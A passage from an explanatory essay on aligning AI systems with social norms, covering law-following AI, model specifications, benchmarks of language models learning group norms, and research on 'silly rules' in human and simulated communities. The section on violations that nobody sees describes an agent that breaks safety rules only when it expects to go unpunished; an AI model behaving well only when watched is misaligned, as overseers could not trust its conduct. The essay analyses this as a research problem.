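A rival proposal is to align AI systems with enacted law. John Nay has argued that legislation and court decisions give AI systems a tested and democratically legitimate source of human values. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 for law-following AI, meaning agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. Law is public, and courts already exist to interpret it, so nobody has to set up a new institution first.

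The 2026 essay calls such efforts worth pursuing but objects that law is incomplete. Law often relies on norms itself. A court deciding whether the worker took reasonable care around the vase has to consider how people in her position normally behave, and a law-following agent would have to predict the court's answer. The two proposals therefore require some of the same skills. But law forbids much less than custom does, which may be an advantage for preventing serious harm, since an agent with fewer prohibitions to interpret has fewer chances to misread one.

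AI companies also write their own standards. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks its models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version includes a default on following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

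This is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend for gaps, but the missing terms come from a different source. OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and bases it on faithfulness to human intent, whereas under a Model Specification Institution, people outside the company would decide what counts as wrong. Both approaches would spare the vase, but they might lead to different results if the retailer were happy to do the official a favour and the trade association's jury objected.

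Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgment, because a model needs judgment most in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

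### Bad norms

Coggins and Steinert object that much of the robotics literature treats norms as good behaviour, although many are not. White Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history, and a robot that had learned their norms would have helped to enforce it. Even a norm that everyone seems to follow may have little support. A study from the 1970s found that white Americans overestimated how many other white people wanted strict segregation. A robot that learned from such people's public behaviour would adopt a norm that most of them privately rejected, and its conduct would make the norm look even more popular.

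The 2018 preprint is open to this objection because it calls for robots to read a community's normative structure "whatever its content." The 2026 essay narrows the claim to democratic societies, where the people can reshape the institution that classifies behaviour. It notes that a society with a respected legal order can change its rules and remain stable, as when the law began to require businesses to serve customers of all races. It also calls for agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental breach, and to tell their principals the likely consequences of a breach.

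This reply only partly succeeds. The commitment to democracy is a value the authors add to Hadfield and Weingast's model, which on its own would describe a stable segregated town equally well. They also want AI agents to take part in punishment, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. People who tire of a norm often stop enforcing it, which is one way bad norms die out. Agents that enforced every norm they detected could make bad norms last longer.

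### Violations that nobody sees

An agent that only avoids punishment has no reason to behave well when it expects to go unpunished, so the 2026 essay distinguishes normative competence from normative compliance. Competence is the ability to predict what a community will classify as wrong and punish, and to act on that prediction. Compliance means following the community's classifications even when a violation would go unpunished.

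The authors measure a newcomer's competence by comparing it with an agent that knows the local norms from the start. If the informed agent averages 100 points across many communities and the newcomer averages 97, the shortfall is 3. Some shortfall is inevitable if the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be penalized. The authors expect that communities with dense sets of rules, including "silly" ones that bring nobody else a direct material benefit, will be easier to learn from.

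They measure compliance by sanction regret, the number of punishable actions an agent takes beyond the number it would take by following the community's established pattern of behaviour. Later actions count for less. Ignoring this discount, a warehouse agent that breaks safety rules five times when the established pattern would involve one breach has a sanction regret of 4, even if the building was empty every time. The agent could still be extremely competent if it chose those times because nobody was there to punish it.

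Defining the quantity does not produce agents that keep it low. Calculating it requires observing every action, and a developer can train only against the violations she finds. The loss that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed in 2018 is more promising here, because it depends on whether the community would judge an action wrongful and ignores the chance of getting caught. The later essay is less clear on this point, because its list of what agents must do includes adjusting their behaviour to the risk of punishment, which by itself would reproduce the problem.

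### What language models already know

The vase example is less convincing than it was in 2018, because language models have learned from human writing that people object to broken vases, without needing a dedicated mechanism for reading norms. The authors argued in 2026 that such general knowledge cannot be enough, because norms vary between groups and keep changing, so an agent has to read them when it acts.

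Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, tested this ability in simulated group chats. Another language model played three or four members of a group with an unstated norm, such as responding to a friend's bad exam results with dark jokes and no sympathy. When the tested model broke the norm, the others rebuked it, mocked it or otherwise showed disapproval. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of at most eight turns.

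After the group showed disapproval, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised, retracted or changed its manner within three turns in 84.3 percent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 79.7 percent, and four open-weight models did so in 57.6 to 71.9 percent. Across all models, the rate was 80.4 percent after a direct rebuke but 61.4 percent after mockery. Since an apology counts as a repair, a polite model could score well without identifying what it had done wrong.

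A model is less likely to do well on another measure just by being polite. Jacniacki and Bilski checked whether models broke a norm less often after their first breach if they had seen more examples of it beforehand. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude and −0.24 for Gemini, and indistinguishable from zero for the other four. Some norms may be easier to keep, which would produce both a late first breach and few later ones, and could explain part of the correlation. But the weaker models should then show the same pattern, and they do not.

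Default behavior had a strong influence on every model. On average, the models complied with the norm 99 percent of the time in groups that used informal address, but 64 percent in groups that used titles. *LoSoNA* (2026), a similar benchmark, focuses on this problem by using chats in which a generic reply tends to break the local norm.

The objection is therefore right about norms that appear throughout human writing, but much weaker for norms that a model has to learn from the group it is interacting with. The two strongest models made some progress even on those, which suggests that general training may supply more normative competence than Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected. Because a model gained nothing by breaking the norm in these chats, they don't show whether it would comply when it had something to gain.

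## Silly rules and what they reveal about a group

Any AI system that reads a community's norms will find many with no apparent purpose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield examined such norms with McKane Andrus of Berkeley in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), a companion to their work on contracts. They argue that these rules help people judge whether their group will enforce the rules that matter.

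The paper's main example comes from *Ontology of the self and material culture* (Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, 2010), a study of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, even the feathers, and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only 9, and they shot most of their game with shotguns. One man makes arrows 2.3 metres long with bright feathers, while the others' are at most 1.7 metres and have only dark feathers. People mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

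An AI system that learned to make arrows by watching these men might copy only the steps that help an arrow fly. Its arrows would work well, but it would break the rules of the people it was working for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit. Following a silly rule, such as a dress code, gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Silly rules can still mean a great deal to the group. The Awá, for example, associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors.

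Enforcing a rule takes effort, so a group would seem better off without silly rules. Most research looks for a benefit in each norm by itself, but Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pervasive Spurious Normativity* that many norms have no direct effect on material well-being. The 2019 paper looks for a benefit in the system of rules as a whole.

### Staying or leaving

The paper builds on Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which ordinary members of a group do the punishing. Members meet in random pairs. In each meeting one is the victim, the other is a bystander, and an outsider called the scofflaw decides whether to break a rule. Every member is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher, and punishers pay a small cost, *c*, to signal what they are. The scofflaw obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains *R*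 when the scofflaw obeys and loses *R* when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing. (The paper's printed formulas would pay a punishing bystander *c* instead of charging her, which looks like a slip.)

Before each meeting, a member can quit the group and receive zero from then on. Leaving *c* aside, she should stay if more than half the members are punishers. She doesn't know the proportion, so she starts with a belief about it, represented by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Her estimate of the proportion is α/(α + β). Following Bayes' rule, she adds 1 to α each time she meets a punisher and 1 to β each time she meets a non-punisher.

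Silly rules help a member because a bystander reveals his type whether the rule at stake is silly or important. The density, *d*, is the share of meetings that silly rules govern. These meetings are added to the important ones, so at *d* = 0.9 a member has ten meetings in the time a member of a group without silly rules has one.

Suppose she begins with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, which gives a weakly held estimate of 0.60. If four of the ten bystanders are punishers, her estimate falls to 5.2/12, or 0.43, and membership no longer looks worthwhile. She has risked a loss in only about one important meeting to learn this. With no silly rules, she would have had a single observation, and her estimate would be 0.73 if that bystander was a punisher or 0.40 if not.

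This comparison requires an adjustment to how members value the future. A member multiplies each later payoff by a discount factor, γ, once per meeting. Extra silly meetings would therefore push the important ones further into the future and make them seem less valuable, so the model replaces γ with

γ_d = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − γ).

If γ and *d* are both 0.9, the new factor is 0.99, and the expected total from important meetings is the same as in a group with no silly rules. Without the adjustment, it would be a tenth as large.

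Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then prove that when *c* is zero, the value of perfect information goes to zero as *d* approaches 1. This value is how much better a member would do on average if she knew the true proportion of punishers from the start. Their proof considers a member who stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides once and for all whether to leave. At *d* = 0.9999 she stays for 100 meetings, of which on average 0.01 are important. As *d* rises further, she observes more bystanders while risking less, so in the limit she decides as well as someone who knew the proportion. The best possible strategy must do at least as well as hers.

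### False alarms and real ones

When signalling lowers members' payoffs, so do silly rules, and the paper uses simulations to compare this loss with the benefit. Each simulation follows 1,000 groups of 100 members, with *R* set to 1. Each timestep is long enough for one important meeting on average.

In the baseline, 60 percent of members are punishers and everyone is fairly sure of this (α = 30, β = 20). Members therefore learn nothing they need to know from silly rules, and groups with more of these rules shrink and collapse more often as the signalling cost rises. At *c* = 0.02, the groups with the most silly rules collapse quickly, while those with the fewest keep their size.

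At *d* = 0.9, a punisher is the bystander in about five of the ten meetings in a timestep, and signalling in them reduces her payoff by 0.10. She is the victim in half of the important meetings and gains 0.2 on average in each of those, or 0.10 per timestep, which only offsets what she loses by signalling.

In the second simulation, the proportion of punishers stays at 60 percent, but members become unsure of it (α = 1.2, β = 0.8). When the signalling cost is low, about 75 percent of the groups at *d* = 0.9 survive for 250 timesteps, with an average of 50 members. Half the members have left by then, even though the group was worth staying in. Less dense groups that survive lose most of their members first. Members of a dense group can wait out a run of bad luck because most meetings risk only the signalling cost.

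In the third simulation, members have the same weak belief, but only 40 percent are punishers, so everyone would do better to leave. Most of the dense groups collapse within a few timesteps, and the others take much longer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the group's collapse adaptability, which is generous. The term suits a model where members can leave without penalty and nobody can repair the group. In a real community, members who noticed that enforcement was failing might start punishing more, and early information would help them do that too. This cannot happen in the model because its members never change type.

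### Do the same people punish both?

The model's result depends on people who punish silly violations also punishing important ones. In a town where people reliably criticise anyone with an uncovered head but ignore bribery, a newcomer who reasoned like the model's members would see the criticism and wrongly become more confident that officials were honest.

Experiments on people give the assumption some indirect support. *Why people follow rules* studied 14,034 online participants. In its baseline experiments, 55 to 70 percent obeyed an arbitrary and costly rule, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. They also expected others to obey. In a separate laboratory experiment, economists measured people's willingness to follow an arbitrary rule, then grouped them with others who had scored similarly, without telling them. The groups of rule-followers sustained cooperation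 in a later game. So obedience to a silly rule can help predict more important behaviour, although the model's assumption is about punishment.

In a study of punishment, Abbink and colleagues found that people enforce a norm of contributing to a group even when the contributions leave the group worse off. This fits the idea that people are generally disposed to punish whatever their group disapproves of, but it also means that this disposition can keep harmful rules going. The disposition may not be the same everywhere. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that the informal rules about how to punish vary substantially across societies.

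None of these experiments tests the model's distinctive prediction that people use the enforcement of silly rules to decide whether a group is worth staying in.

The model also leaves out most of the burden of silly rules. Its rule-breakers are outsiders, so members never have to obey any rules themselves. The Awá men's four hours a day are largely time spent obeying, which the model doesn't count. Its results therefore apply best to rules that are easy to follow, such as which hand to use in a greeting.

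### Practice at punishing

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) propose a different benefit. They suggest that silly rules give a group practice at punishing, which makes the important rules easier to learn.

They trained populations of 12 agents, eight at a time, in a game where agents collect berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, the berries it collects are worth only 1 point each. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has great difficulty working out which one did the damage. Any agent can zap another, which costs the zapper 20 points and the target 35. The experiment compares three conditions:

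- With no rules, zapping never pays.
- With an important rule, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, and whoever zaps it gains 15 points.
- With an added silly rule, eating one kind of harmless berry has the same effect.

Köster and colleagues use "important" for any rule that directly affects welfare, and the important rule in their study protects the agent that follows it. Under the 2019 definition, an important rule must benefit someone else, so this one would count as silly.

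Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules but never without rules, and those with the silly rule spent less time poisoned. Agents first stopped zapping those that had done nothing wrong, then got better at zapping offenders, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. The silly rule produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at zapping them. Late in training, agents with two forbidden berries ate fewer of them in total than agents with one.

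Each correct zap still reduces the group's total by 20 points, and each mistaken one reduces it by 55. The silly rule nevertheless raised the group's total return in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal stretches of training, and the first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, gives the same statistics but places them one stretch earlier. In both versions the gain occurs in the middle of training, so the silly rule speeds up learning without permanently raising the group's total return.

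The preprint also reports that some populations with only the important rule relapsed into zapping indiscriminately, while none with the silly rule did. Its experiments varied the number of agents, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison worked. The silly rule tended to help more in crowded or difficult settings, though not consistently, and it helped most with eight agents, the number in the main experiment.

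Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by putting each one in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the silly rule were more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry and quicker to zap an offender. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training later avoided the poison much better (a correlation of −0.86). In populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.46, which could be due to chance.

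This is good evidence that practice can matter for agents that start with no knowledge. It is weaker evidence about people, who mostly know how to show disapproval long before they meet a particular rule. The game also builds in the assumption that was a problem for the earlier model, because an offender looks the same whichever berry it ate, and zapping it earns the same reward.

### Other reasons for silly rules

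Groups may have these rules for simpler reasons. The rules may let people signal membership with little effort, which helps them find others who will cooperate with them. They may also survive because nobody can tell which inherited customs matter, so each generation copies all of them. Köster and colleagues accept that both explanations have some truth, but doubt that they explain why there are so many silly rules, since a group could manage with fewer.

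*Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests an even simpler explanation, that people tend to like what is familiar and that unexpected behaviour makes them uneasy and so less friendly. On this view, the Awá man's neighbours might mock him just because his arrows look strange. Hernando and colleagues give a richer account, in which making and using arrows is part of an Awá man's sense of self, and neither function nor symbolism is enough to explain the practice.

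Silly rules could carry information even if all of these explanations are true, because an onlooker can learn from a rebuke no matter what prompted it. But how much she learns depends on the reason for the rebuke. If people mock long arrows for being unfamiliar, their mockery may be a poor guide to whether they would confront a thief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say they will show that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules "for good functional reasons." Their model can't show this, because each group in it has its rules from the start. Köster and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that a benefit to the group does not establish why the rules evolved.

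### Two mistakes a machine could make

The 2019 paper predicts two errors by an AI system that does not distinguish silly rules from important ones. One is to expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place. Important rules usually change only for a reason, while silly rules can change for any reason or none. A delivery robot that moved to a new country should therefore be fairly confident that people there object to dangerous driving, but much less sure which clothes they consider indecent.

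The second error arises when a system cannot follow every rule. If it treated every rule it saw people enforce as equally important, it would compromise on all of them equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it should follow the important rules and compromise on the silly ones.

This advice is sensible for someone who already knows which rules are silly, but that is difficult to find out. People punish violations of both silly and important rules, so the strength of their reaction is an unreliable guide. A rule's apparent purpose can also mislead. The preprint by Köster and colleagues describes a custom among some Latin American groups of adding ash to the pot when cooking maize. The cooks generally cannot explain it except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. An AI system that was short of time and classified the ash as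 silly would leave out the step that prevents the disease.

The advice is also hard to reconcile with the authors' example of the sacred vase. Avoiding the vase brings no obvious material benefit to anyone, so the rule looks silly, yet they expected a well-aligned robot to respect it even when doing so delayed urgent medical supplies. A system would have to know how much a rule means to people as well as what it does for them, and the distinction between silly and important rules covers only what it does for them.

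Researchers have since also used silly rules to test models' normative competence. *Reading the Room* (2026) gives language models 48 invented norms, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble", and *NormGym* (2026) places a newcomer in a simulated community with one of 50 hidden norms. A model cannot have learned such rules from its training data, so if it follows them, it must have learned them from the group. These tests leave open whether silly rules make a community's important rules easier to learn.

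### Machines that ignore silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by asking, without answering, whether people would lose information they rely on if many machines joined a human group and ignored its silly rules.

Their model suggests how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines make up a quarter of a group in which 60 percent of the people are punishers. The machines always act against violations of important rules and never against violations of silly ones. Members would then meet a punisher in 45 percent of meetings involving silly rules and 70 percent of those involving important ones. At *d* = 0.9, a member who pooled her observations, as the model's members do, would estimate the share of punishers at 47.5 percent and leave, even though violations of important rules had become more likely to be punished. She could avoid this mistake by recognising the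 machines and disregarding them in meetings involving silly rules, but she would still have fewer observations of people.

Making the machines enforce silly rules creates a different problem. A person's rebuke shows what that person is willing to do, but a machine that rebukes people because a company trained it to reveals little about the neighbours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worry that enforcement by robots could also make arbitrary norms rigid and change their meaning. Coggins and Steinert give one reason for concern, which is that some researchers train agents to follow norms using children's stories, and stories from even ten years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned. The problem is worse for silly rules because they can change for no reason, so there would be no change in circumstances from which a machine could detect that a rule had gone.
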